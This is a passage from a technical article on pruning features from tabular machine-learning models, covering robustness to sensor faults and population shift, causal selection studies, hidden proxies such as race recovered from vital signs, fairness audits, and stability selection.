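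The five outer folds will often select different features. To get the final list, the practitioner runs the inner procedure once more on all the rows. The nested score estimates how well models built by this procedure predict new cases from the same population. It only approximates the performance of the one model that goes into use, and it doesn't measure performance on cases from a different population.

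## Does a pruned model hold up when the data or population change?

A held-out test set, even in nested cross-validation, comes from the same source as the training data. The same sensors and staff produced both, and features that are correlated in one are also correlated in the other. If two features carry the same information, the test correctly shows that deleting one barely reduces performance, but it can't show what happens when the remaining feature later becomes unreliable.

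Suppose a hospital's table records diabetes twice, once as a diagnosis code and once as a prescription for insulin. The prescription column adds almost no information beyond the code, so a practitioner deletes it. Later the hospital changes its coding system, and for some months many diabetic patients have no code. The full model could still use their prescriptions, but the pruned model treats them as people without diabetes.

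### A spare thermometer

In an invented example, a model estimates the true outdoor temperature, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, from two thermometers. Each thermometer has an independent random error with a variance of 0.25. The best model with both thermometers gives each a weight of 4/9 and has an average squared error of 1/(1 + 2/0.25), or 0.11. The best model with one thermometer gives it a weight of 0.8 and has an average squared error of 0.20. The thermometers are equally good, so which one ranks lower and is removed depends on chance.

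Thermometer A then develops a fault. The table gives each model's squared error if A sticks at its average reading and if it reads one unit too high.

| Model | Both work | A stuck at its average | A reads 1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both thermometers | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Only B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

When thermometer A sticks, the full model predicts 4/9 of B's reading, which misses 5/9 of the true temperature, so its error is (5/9)² + (4/9)² × 0.25 = 0.36. A model pruned of A does better, because retraining gave B the right weight for predicting alone. If B was pruned instead, the model now predicts the average temperature regardless of the weather. If the two thermometers are equally likely to stick, a pruned model's expected error after a fault is 0.60, compared with 0.36 for the full model. Both pruned models have the same error on ordinary held-out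 data.

Even when A is known to be unreliable and B never fails, deleting A helps only if A is stuck more than 36 per cent of the time. Keeping both thermometers also makes faults easier to notice, because the two readings normally differ by only about 0.7. Once staff know that A has failed, they can replace its reading with 0.8 times B's, which reduces the full model's error to 0.20. These benefits depend on the thermometers failing separately, which they won't do if they share a power supply.

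In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' performance drops when features become unavailable after training. They used 12 public datasets and replaced each missing numerical feature with its training average. On the four tasks with two possible outcomes, the accuracy of LightGBM, a package for boosted trees, fell by an average of 6.5 per cent when a fifth of the features were missing and 19 per cent when two fifths were. The accuracy of a standard neural network fell by 2.4 and 6.2 per cent. The loss grew roughly in line with the importance of the missing features, measured by their correlation with the outcome. Cheng and colleagues did not compare pruned models with full ones, so we can't tell from their results whether pruning makes the loss worse.

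### Spreading weight over many features

A model that relies a little on each of many features should degrade less when one of them fails. Globerson and Roweis (2006) built a training method on this idea in *Nightmare at Test Time*. Their examples are camera pixels that die and spam filters that rely on a topical word such as "hurricane", which may soon vanish from spam.

Their method trains a linear classifier against an imagined opponent. For each training row, the opponent sets to zero the *K* features that most support the correct answer. Training then minimises

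$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\bigl[1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+s_i\bigr]_+,\qquad s_i=\max_{|J|=K}\sum_{j\in J}y_iw_jx_{ij}.$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 or −1, *w* holds the weights, and the bracket with a plus sign means that negative values are set to zero. *C* sets how much errors matter compared with large weights. Without $s_i$, this is an ordinary support vector machine. An opponent who can delete one feature leaves nothing if a single feature contributes 3 to the correct answer, but leaves 2 if three features contribute 1 each, which is enough for a loss of zero.

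Globerson and Roweis first tested their method on simulated data with one dominant feature among 20. As they deleted that feature from more of the test rows, the ordinary classifier's error rose, while their method's error stayed about the same. On images of handwritten digits, their method's error also rose more slowly as they removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels. On one spam collection, their method did better even with no words removed. On another, its advantage disappeared after about 20 words were removed, when both methods did no better than always predicting the more common class.

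These tests used very small training sets, such as 50 emails. Globerson and Roweis also tuned both methods on data with as many features deleted as in the test data, but a practitioner rarely knows in advance how many features will fail. The evidence against pruning is also indirect. They compared two ways of weighting a full set of features, and the results bear on pruning because a pruned model can't spread its weight over features it no longer has.

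Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that sparsity conflicts with a different kind of robustness. A sparse algorithm gives many features a weight of zero, as the lasso does. "Stable" here doesn't refer to rankings or broken sensors. It means that removing any one training row hardly changes the loss on any possible case:

$$\bigl|L(f_S,z)-L(f_{S\setminus i},z)\bigr|\le\beta_m\quad\text{for all }S,\ i,\ z.$$

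Here *S* is a training set of *m* rows, *i* is the removed row, and *z* is the case to predict. The limit $\beta_m$ must shrink towards zero as *m* grows, and for ridge regression it shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. Xu and colleagues showed that a sparse algorithm can't meet this requirement.

Two thermometers, A and B, illustrate the reason. They agree in every training row except one, where A reads 0, B reads 10, and the outcome is 0. With that row included, the lasso can fit it perfectly by putting all the weight on A. Without it, the columns are identical and the lasso's penalty is the same however it divides the weight, so it may put everything on B. It then predicts ten times B's weight for the omitted row instead of 0. Adding more rows where the thermometers agree doesn't help, because they don't distinguish the two columns. With enough rows, ridge regression divides the weight almost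 evenly whether or not the exceptional row is included, so its prediction for that row is wrong either way but hardly changes.

The theorem is about the worst possible dataset, so it doesn't show that sparse models usually predict badly. It also doesn't apply to ridge regression on a fixed list of features, however short. The instability comes from using the data to choose between nearly identical features, which importance-based pruning also does.

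### Features that matter more in another population

A feature can be nearly useless in one population and important in another. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model trained in West Virginia without education data and then used in Maryland. Education levels differ between the two states, so the relationship between the remaining features and the outcome differs too.

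Suppose that 60 per cent of graduates and 20 per cent of other people have a high income in both West Virginia and Maryland (these numbers are invented). If 20 per cent of West Virginians are graduates, a model trained there without the education feature learns an average rate of 28 per cent. In Maryland, where 40 per cent are graduates, the true rate is 36 per cent. A model that kept education would predict the correct rate in both states.

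The importance score can hide this risk because it depends on how much the feature varies in the training data. Suppose being a graduate adds 0.4 to the prediction. If a share *p* of people are graduates, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 2 × 0.4 × *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.128 when 20 per cent are graduates but only 0.016 when 2 per cent are, although the effect on each graduate is the same. In a case study of one dataset, *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) found that the ten features most closely associated with the outcome differed significantly between the training data and the shifted test data.

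### Can pruning remove misleading features?

The opposing argument is that a smaller model may transfer better. Some features are *spurious*, meaning they predict the outcome in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere. A model without them doesn't depend on that link, so its predictions don't get worse when the link fails. On this view, causes of the outcome are safer inputs because the way they produce it should stay the same.

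Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with a simulation. In a simplified version, the outcome is

$$y=x+s\,r+\text{noise},$$

where *x* is a cause, *r* is a non-causal feature, and both features and the noise are independent with a variance of 1. In training, *s* is 1. When *s* changes, the squared error is 1 + (1 − *s*)² for a model with both features and 1 + *s*² for a model with only *x*. If the link stays the same, the full model wins by 1 to 2. If it reverses, so that *s* is −1, the full model loses by 5 to 2. The two are equal at *s* = ½, so deleting *r* pays only if the link loses more than half its strength.

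This argument supports deleting spurious features, but importance pruning deletes low-ranked ones. It keeps the spurious features that can do the most damage, because they rank high. In the example, *r* has the same coefficient as *x* and would rank equally high. If its coefficient were only 0.1, it would probably be deleted, but even a complete reversal would then add only 0.04 to the full model's error.

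*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) looks for sets of features that give prediction errors that are low on average and vary little across several environments. The paper reports that the features it selects give better predictions on shifted data than those chosen by competing methods. The method needs training data already divided into environments, a division that an importance ranking computed on one pooled table doesn't use.

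### Causal features on 16 real tasks

The largest test of the causal argument on tabular data found no benefit from removing features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) trained models on some populations and tested them on others, across 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they used published research to identify the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a larger set that at least arguably influence it. In the diabetes task, where the populations were racial groups, 4 of the 25 features were clearly causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 were at least arguably causal.

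Models with all the features were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the original and the new populations. Their accuracy also often fell less in the new population. In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt added features that the outcome itself causes, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task. These features improved accuracy in the new population every time, although in theory they should transfer badly.

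The causal models performed poorly partly because they had so few features to use. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, only five of the 7,491 features counted as clearly causal. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

In a further check that is closer to ordinary pruning, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of features for each task and looked for any that significantly beat the full set in the new population. They found a few, all in a task that predicts whether students answer a question correctly. All of these subsets lacked the feature for the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome. The check gives little reason to expect pruning to improve transfer, but it doesn't show that pruning does harm, because a subset could match the full set without beating it.

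Machlanski and colleagues replied that these datasets don't test the theory. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many "causal" features, such as place of birth in the income task, had the least consistent relationship with the outcome, while many non-causal features had a nearly constant relationship with it. They concluded that the causal labels were wrong or that unmeasured causes were interfering. Salaudeen (2024) similarly argues in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset tests causal methods only if its spurious links reverse or weaken enough in the new population.

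The reply is a stronger defense of the theory than of the practice. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their results are consistent with the theory and contradict only the idea that its assumptions hold in typical tabular data. If researchers who consult the literature can't reliably identify the features with constant effects, a practitioner with an importance ranking is unlikely to do better.

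Nastl and Hardt also suggest why full models transfer well. If each population is a different mix of the same kinds of people, and the features distinguish those kinds, the best classifier is the same in all of them. In the example of the two states, the features do this only when the table includes education.

Choosing features because they look the same in every group can also fail. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) kept only the 257 features that showed no significant difference between groups. A model trained on a control group using these features predicted stress poorly in people with opioid use disorder. A feature can have the same average in two groups and still be unrelated to stress, or related to it differently in each.

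A small labelled sample from the new population can help decide which features to drop. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues studied this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026). They assume a practitioner has *M* candidate sets of features, a model trained on each in the old population, and *n* labelled rows from the new one. With enough old data and a limited shift in the features, the practitioner can benefit from the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by more than about log(*M*)/*n*. With two candidates and 100 rows, that is about 0.007, ignoring a constant factor. No method can reliably exploit a smaller gap. Picking the candidate with the lowest validation error may need a gap nearer 1/√*n*, or 0.1. Knowing which features to drop is most useful when the shift is large, because large shifts produce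 large gaps.

### Small groups in a global average

Pruning can also harm some people when the population hasn't changed. Suppose a column records a rare blood disorder that raises the predicted risk by 0.5 for 1 per cent of patients, which is an average effect of 0.005 across all patients. Another column moves every patient's prediction up or down by 0.02, so it ranks higher although it matters little to anyone. SHAP measures effects relative to the average prediction, so it also gives the other 99 per cent of patients a value of −0.005 each. This raises the disorder column's score to 0.0099, but that is still about half the other column's 0.02, and pruning by rank would remove the disorder column first.

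Permutation importance under squared loss reverses the order because squaring gives large effects more weight. The disorder scores 0.0050 and the other column 0.0008. But the test after pruning still averages the error over all patients. If no other feature indicates the disorder, deleting its column raises the overall squared error by only 0.0025, while the error for patients who have the disorder rises by 0.245. A test set of 1,000 patients would contain about ten such patients.

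But pruning doesn't always hurt small groups. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained a neural network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether each person was wearing lipstick. They then removed a column recording whether the person was wearing earrings, but left the photographs unchanged.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the column | Accuracy without it |
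|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, but it rose by 26 points for the smallest group and fell by 11 points for people wearing both earrings and lipstick. The column had improved predictions where earrings and lipstick went together and worsened them where they didn't. Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang deleted hair colour but kept earrings, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent.

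Mentch and Zhou's noise columns showed that deleting a feature can hurt even when it adds no information, and Khani and Liang's theory gives another reason. Suppose the outcome is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and a redundant feature *s* equals *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training row has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* is 1 and the outcome is 2. Training finds the weights that fit this row with the smallest sum of squares. Without *s*, the weights are 2 for *z*₁ and 0 for *z*₂. With *s*, *z*₁ and *s* each get a weight of 1, which in effect gives *z*₂ a weight of α. If α is 2, this matches the true weight of *z*₂, so deleting *s* does harm. If α is −2, the effective weight is further from 2 than 0 is, so deleting *s* helps. The effect is largest for groups of people in which *z*₂ varies most.

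This mechanism operates only when there are too few rows to determine the weights, and in one of Khani and Liang's experiments the gap between the two models shrank as they added training data. As a partial remedy, they trained the model without the earrings column to imitate the full model's predictions on 50,000 unlabelled photographs. Overall accuracy recovered to 83.2 per cent, but accuracy for people wearing both rose only to 85.2 per cent. Accuracy for people wearing only earrings kept nearly all its gain.

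Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, measured how automatic feature selection changes the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often a model correctly identifies people who have the favourable outcome. They applied three selection methods from a standard software library to six datasets, on subjects such as income, criminal justice and heart disease. Selection widened the gap in 10 of the 18 combinations of dataset and method and narrowed it in two, but never changed it by more than 5 percentage points.

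Monjezi and colleagues then generated similar datasets from causal diagrams consistent with the original data. In two versions of a census dataset whose diagrams differed in the direction of one arrow, the same selection method widened the gap by 23 points in one and narrowed it by 8 in the other. When they also simulated a change in how common the outcome was, one selection method widened the gap on the heart data by up to 16 points and another by up to 12. They searched for versions of the data that gave conflicting results, so these figures show what can happen but not what is typical. The selection methods scored features one at a time, without SHAP, so the effect may be larger or smaller with SHAP-based pruning.

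## Can a pruned model still depend on a removed feature?

After a feature is removed, other features may still contain much of the same information. A *proxy* is a remaining feature, or a combination of them, that carries this information. Proxies are a large part of why pruning often does little harm to accuracy. They become a problem when someone removes a feature to stop the model from relying on it, for instance because the feature is a patient's race or because the model has learned something dangerous from it.

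### How a proxy takes over

Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The outcome depends only on x2, and x2 is related to x1:

$$y=x_2,\qquad x_2=0.8\,x_1+e,$$

where the noise *e* is independent of x1. A linear model with both features gives x2 a coefficient of 1 and x1 a coefficient of 0. If the practitioner deletes x2 and retrains, the model has to fit *y* = 0.8x1 + *e*, so x1 gets a coefficient of 0.8.

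In the old importance chart, x2 had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.80 and x1 had zero. In the new chart, x1 has a score of 0.64, and x2 does not appear because it is no longer an input.

The pruned model's predictions still follow x2 across cases, even though changing x2 for a single case while holding x1 fixed no longer changes the prediction. Among cases where x2 is one unit above average, x1 averages 0.8, so the prediction averages 0.64. The full model would have predicted 1, so nearly two thirds of the difference in predictions between cases with high and low x2 remains.

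Several weak proxies can together replace a removed feature, and they are harder to spot than a single proxy. Suppose the table has ten columns in place of x1, each equal to x2 plus its own independent error with a variance of 9. Each column explains only 10 per cent of the variance of x2, but all ten together explain 53 per cent. After x2 is removed, each column gets a SHAP score of 0.13, so none of them looks like a replacement for x2, which scored 0.80.

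### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known example of a model learning something dangerous from a feature comes from a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

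The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide on admission could have sent them home without that care.

Caruana and colleagues later used data from the project, covering 14,199 patients and 46 features, to train a *generalised additive model*. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and their version also included a few terms for pairs of features. Anyone can plot these terms to see what the model has learned. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random forest, and it had learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Caruana and colleagues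 proposed repairing the model by setting the asthma term to zero or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

The 2015 paper lists deleting the asthma column as one way to repair the neural network, but the researchers rejected the network because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it contained. The paper also warns that removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of the remaining features, because the features are correlated.

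Caruana took a firmer position in later talks. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) states that removing the variables for asthma, chest pain and heart disease can't solve the problem. The slides of *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, another 2017 talk, add that deleting such variables before training hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. The advice in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) was to skip feature selection, train on everything and "let model become as biased as it can be", then edit the terms.

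None of these sources reports the result of removing asthma and retraining the model, so the argument is based on correlation between features, not a measured effect. An invented example shows how the effect would work. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have asthma, and 4 per cent of them die, compared with 12 per cent of everyone else. Wheezing has no effect on the death rate, but 60 per cent of asthmatics wheeze and only 10 per cent of other patients do. The table gives the predicted risk of death.

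| Model | Asthma, wheezing | Asthma, no wheezing | No asthma, wheezing | No asthma, no wheezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 4% | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Asthma deleted, model retrained | 8.8% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Asthma term set to zero | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

When the asthma feature is deleted before training, wheezing appears to protect patients, because 40 per cent of those who wheeze have asthma. The average predicted risk is still lower for asthmatics (9.9 per cent) than for other patients (11.3 per cent). The model also underestimates the risk for wheezing patients without asthma, at 8.8 per cent instead of 12. Setting the asthma term to zero after training avoids both problems, because the full model learned that wheezing doesn't matter.

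The edited model is not right either. Asthmatics who don't receive intensive care probably have a higher than average risk, but the data contain too few of them to show how much higher. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) worked with a physician to edit the same pneumonia model, using an interactive tool called GAM Changer. They set the asthma effect to zero and called this a conservative first step.

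Editing one term also fully corrects an effect only if the whole effect is in that term. Part of it could be in the terms for chronic lung disease or chest pain, and Caruana warned in his 2017 slides that an effect can be shifted out of a feature's own curve into the terms for pairs of features, where it is harder to see. Some practitioners distrust editing altogether. Of the seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer, one thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern, and another worried that people could add any relationship they liked. To limit this risk, the tool records every edit and shows which patients it affects.

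A column like asthma applies to few patients, so it tends to get a low average score, as with the rare blood disorder in the previous section. Importance pruning could easily delete it. Once the column is gone, no chart can show that the model treats asthmatics as low-risk.

### Recovering a removed attribute

The same mechanism lets a model discriminate by race or sex without having either as an input. Developers often delete such protected attributes, an approach known as *fairness through unawareness*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls it ineffective, because a person's browsing history or the first name on their résumé can reveal their gender.

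Researchers measure how much information about a removed attribute remains by training a second model to predict it and reporting that model's AUC. In the result that drew the most attention, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, although radiologists generally believe they can't see race in such images.

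Gichoya and colleagues could not find what in an X-ray lets a model predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. In most cases, a model given one ninth of an X-ray predicted race almost as well as one given the whole image. Deleting a few suspect inputs would therefore have done little to prevent the prediction.

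Recovery is not always this easy. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), models predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well to another hospital. The researchers attribute the models' partial success in predicting race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

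Tables with few columns can also reveal race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted the race of intensive-care patients using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They compared groups matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The AUC was 0.74 for distinguishing Black from White patients, 0.74 for Black from Hispanic patients, and 0.67 for Hispanic from White patients.

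Much of this information about race came from the pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin and is affected by skin colour. With oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, the AUC for distinguishing Black from White patients was 0.72. It fell to 0.60 when oxygen was measured from an artery instead. A hospital that deletes race from its records could therefore still have traces of it in its oximeter readings.

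### Available information and used information

A high AUC shows that the removed attribute can be predicted from the remaining features, but not that the model uses it to anyone's disadvantage. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* If a disease is more common in one group, the internal values of a model that uses only symptoms will differ between the groups. An auditor could then infer group membership from those values, even though the model only detects the disease.

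Parikh and colleagues trained models without the protected attribute, then tried to recover it from the models' internal values. The AUC was 0.93 on Adult, a widely used income dataset, and 0.63 on credit data from Taiwan. They then forced these values to look the same in every group. On Adult, the AUC for the original prediction task fell from 0.89 to 0.79, while the gap in error rates between groups grew from 0.28 to 0.40. On a Dutch dataset, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

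The damage has a simple cause. If a model must make positive predictions equally often in two groups, its error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ satisfy

$$e_0+e_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|,$$

where π is the share of each group that truly has the outcome. If 40 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other have a disease, the two error rates must add up to at least 30 per cent. Hunting down every proxy can therefore do harm, and it also costs accuracy when the proxies are good predictors. But the argument takes the recorded outcomes as correct, which they may not be if they reflect past discrimination.

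### Choosing features for fairness with REFRESH

SHAP values can help to choose features for a purpose other than accuracy. Sharma, Lecue and colleagues (2023), in *REFRESH*, start from a model whose features someone has already selected for accuracy. They look for changes to the feature set that improve a second aim, such as fairness, without training a model for every candidate set:

1. Train one model on all the features and compute the SHAP values for every case.
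2. Put strongly correlated features into groups.
3. Estimate what a model without each group would predict.
4. Score these estimated predictions for fairness and rank the groups.
5. Remove features from the groups that harm fairness most, add unused features from those that help, and retrain.

The third step saves the computing time. Because SHAP values add up to the prediction, the method simply subtracts those of group *G*:

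$$f_{-G}(x)\approx f(x)-\sum_{j\in G}\phi_j(x).$$

Subtracting SHAP values would fail badly for single features. In the example with x1 and x2, subtracting the SHAP values of x2 leaves the same prediction for everyone, whereas the retrained model predicts 0.8 times x1. REFRESH avoids this mistake by grouping features that correlate above 0.7. It would remove x1 and x2 together, and the estimate would then be exact. Sharma and colleagues saw the same problem in data on 307,511 loan applications. When they subtracted one feature at a time, the estimated AUC was always lower than the retrained model's, because another feature in the group replaced the removed one during retraining. When they subtracted whole groups, the estimates were close.

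The approximation assumes that the remaining groups contain no information about the removed one. If x1 and x2 correlated at 0.6, REFRESH would put them in separate groups and miss that the model could rely on x1 in place of x2. It would also miss the ten weak proxies, since each correlates with x2 at only 0.32. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some data don't divide neatly into groups.

Groups must also not interact. Suppose a model predicts the product of two independent features, each with a mean of zero. SHAP assigns half of the product to each feature, so subtracting one feature's share leaves half the product, which no model could compute from the other feature alone.

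Both errors affect only the search, because the last step trains real models and measures their fairness. For the loan data, Sharma and colleagues trained 121 alternatives to a model with 184 features. One was slightly fairer and slightly more accurate than the original, while many others were fairer but less accurate. Fairness here meant that both groups received positive predictions equally often, the same condition that can increase error rates when the groups' true rates differ.

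### What an auditor can check

An importance chart can't show whether a pruned model still depends on a removed feature, and people can deliberately build models whose explanation scores hide a dependence. To check for one, an auditor needs the removed feature's values for at least some cases.

With that column, the auditor can train a model to predict the removed feature from the remaining ones and test it on held-out rows. The result depends on the type of model the auditor chooses. For Black and White patients, logistic regression recovered race from the vital signs with an AUC of only 0.61, while boosted trees reached 0.74. The auditor can also try to recover the feature from the pruned model's predictions, which shows how much of the information reached the output. Recovering it there still doesn't prove misuse, because accurate predictions will differ between groups whenever the true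 outcomes do.

An average such as the AUC can also hide a small set of people whose group is obvious. Suppose a code appears for 5 per cent of a group's members and for nobody else. The code identifies those people as members with certainty, but its AUC is only 0.525.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper by an employee of the lender Upstart, proposes a test for such pockets. It divides a feature's values into regions and finds the region with the largest share of group members. It flags the feature if this share reaches

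$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where π is the group's share of the whole population and *B* is how many times more likely a group member must be than a non-member to fall in that region. With π = 0.2 and *B* = 19, the threshold is 0.83. In one simulation, a feature had an AUC of 0.52 although group members made up 91 per cent of its most revealing region.

Choosing *B* is a policy decision, and smaller regions produce more false alarms. The test also checks one feature at a time, so it would pass all ten weak proxies.

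A second check compares the pruned model's predictions and errors across the values of the removed feature. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained one model with race and one without it on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The AUCs were 0.839 and 0.838, so someone testing only accuracy would have concluded that race was unnecessary. But including race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients.

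Removing race therefore brought the groups' predictions closer together, but it probably left most of the gap. In the validation data, the hospital admitted 43.5 per cent of White patients and 25.1 per cent of Hispanic patients. If the model with race matched these averages, the model without race still predicted rates about 11.5 points apart. Age and severity of illness may justify some of that difference, and some may come from proxies for unequal care, but the comparison can't separate the two.

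Comparing errors across groups can uncover the kind of uneven accuracy described in the previous section, but it relies on the recorded outcomes. In the pneumonia example, asthmatics had a recorded death rate of 4 per cent. The unedited model predicts exactly that rate and would pass, while the edited model predicts 11.2 per cent and would appear to overstate their risk. An auditor who looked only at errors would therefore choose the unedited model, and asthmatics would be sent home.

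Teams can repeat these checks after each retraining if they keep the removed column for audits but not for training. They also need to keep collecting its data, because the relationship between the proxies and the removed feature may change after the deletion. This doesn't help with proxies for features that were never recorded.

Lenders often don't have data on applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair with respect to the estimated attribute and unfair with respect to the true one. In an extreme case, if no applicant's estimated chance of belonging to a minority exceeds one half, the best guess assigns everyone to the majority, and the audit has no groups to compare.

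The main objection to keeping the column is privacy. Deleting a feature to prevent leaks achieves little if a copy remains in an audit file, and a stored record of a person's race or illness is more exact than anything an intruder could infer from proxies. Staff might also use the column for purposes that the people it describes never agreed to. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a third party could hold the sensitive data and return only a fairness score to the developers. However, the third party could still suffer a breach, and a single score gives the developers little help in finding the cause of a problem. Collecting the feature only from a sample of volunteers would expose fewer people, but the volunteers may differ from everyone else, and the sample may include too few members of small groups.

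## Which procedures make removal safer?

Several procedures reduce the risk of deleting the wrong features. Most make the ranking more stable or limit one kind of mistake, and the mistake they limit is often keeping a useless feature rather than deleting a useful one. Only retraining the model without the features tests the deletion directly. Retraining for every possible set of features would take too long, so the other procedures help choose which deletions to test.

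### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a way to steady any method that selects features:

1. Draw a random half of the rows.
2. Run the selection method on that half, for instance by training a model and keeping the *q* features with the highest SHAP scores.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every feature that at least a share π of the runs selected.

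They recommend a π between 0.6 and 0.9. If *p* is the number of features and *V* is the number of useless features kept, then under two assumptions

$$\mathbb{E}(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

With 200 features, ten selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 200) = 0.625, so the procedure keeps fewer than one useless feature on average.

The bound is easiest to derive for a variant from Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011), which draws the halves in pairs, so that the two halves of each pair share no rows. Suppose each useless feature has at most a *q*/*p* = 0.05 chance of selection in any one half. The chance that both halves of a pair select it is then at most 0.05² = 0.0025. To be selected in 90 per cent of all the halves, the feature must be selected in both halves of at least 80 per cent of the pairs. The probability of that is at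 most 0.0025/0.8, or about 0.003, so the expected number of useless features that reach 90 per cent is at most 0.625 out of 200.

Two assumptions limit the chance of selecting a useless feature to *q*/*p*. The selection method must do no worse than random guessing, and it must be equally likely to select any of the useless features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the second assumption is stronger than one would wish. It fails if some useless features correlate with useful ones and others don't. Shah and Samworth need neither assumption, but their bound applies to features that the method rarely selects, which are not necessarily useless.

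Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes. They shuffled all but six of the genes, which made the shuffled genes useless for prediction. A lasso tuned by cross-validation still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly, and all six did when they also randomly varied the lasso's penalty on each gene.

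This bound limits how many useless features are kept, but in pruning, deleting useful features is the more important error. In the example with 200 features, each run selects only ten, so at most 11 features can reach the threshold of 0.9. The procedure deletes the other 189 or more, however many of them are useful. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) therefore advises making *q* large enough to include every useful feature. But raising *q* from 10 to 30 raises the bound on useless features from 0.625 to 5.6.

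Shah and Samworth also bound the number of wrong deletions when the threshold for keeping a feature is below one half. Suppose the selection method picks each of ten features in more than 90 per cent of half-samples. A single run would miss fewer than one of the ten on average. Deleting only features that fewer than 30 per cent of the runs selected would lose, on average, at most a quarter as many of the ten as a single run would.

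A careful practitioner could use two thresholds, keeping features selected in more than 90% of runs, deleting those selected in fewer than 30%, and testing the rest by retraining. In the prostate cancer study, smoking history and state of residence were each selected in just under half the runs, so both would have been tested by retraining.

### How correlated features split the vote

Neither bound protects features that share a signal. If a lasso keeps one of ten nearly identical thermometers in every run, and each is equally likely to be kept, each has a selection rate of about 10 per cent. A threshold of 30 per cent would delete all ten, even though every run kept one.

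In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) proved that this can happen with two close proxies for an important hidden variable. They also simulated 200 rows with ten noisy measurements of a hidden variable, ten features with weaker effects and 80 useless features. Any one of the ten measurements would have been the best single feature for prediction, but many of the weaker features had higher selection rates. Stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone for most numbers of features kept.

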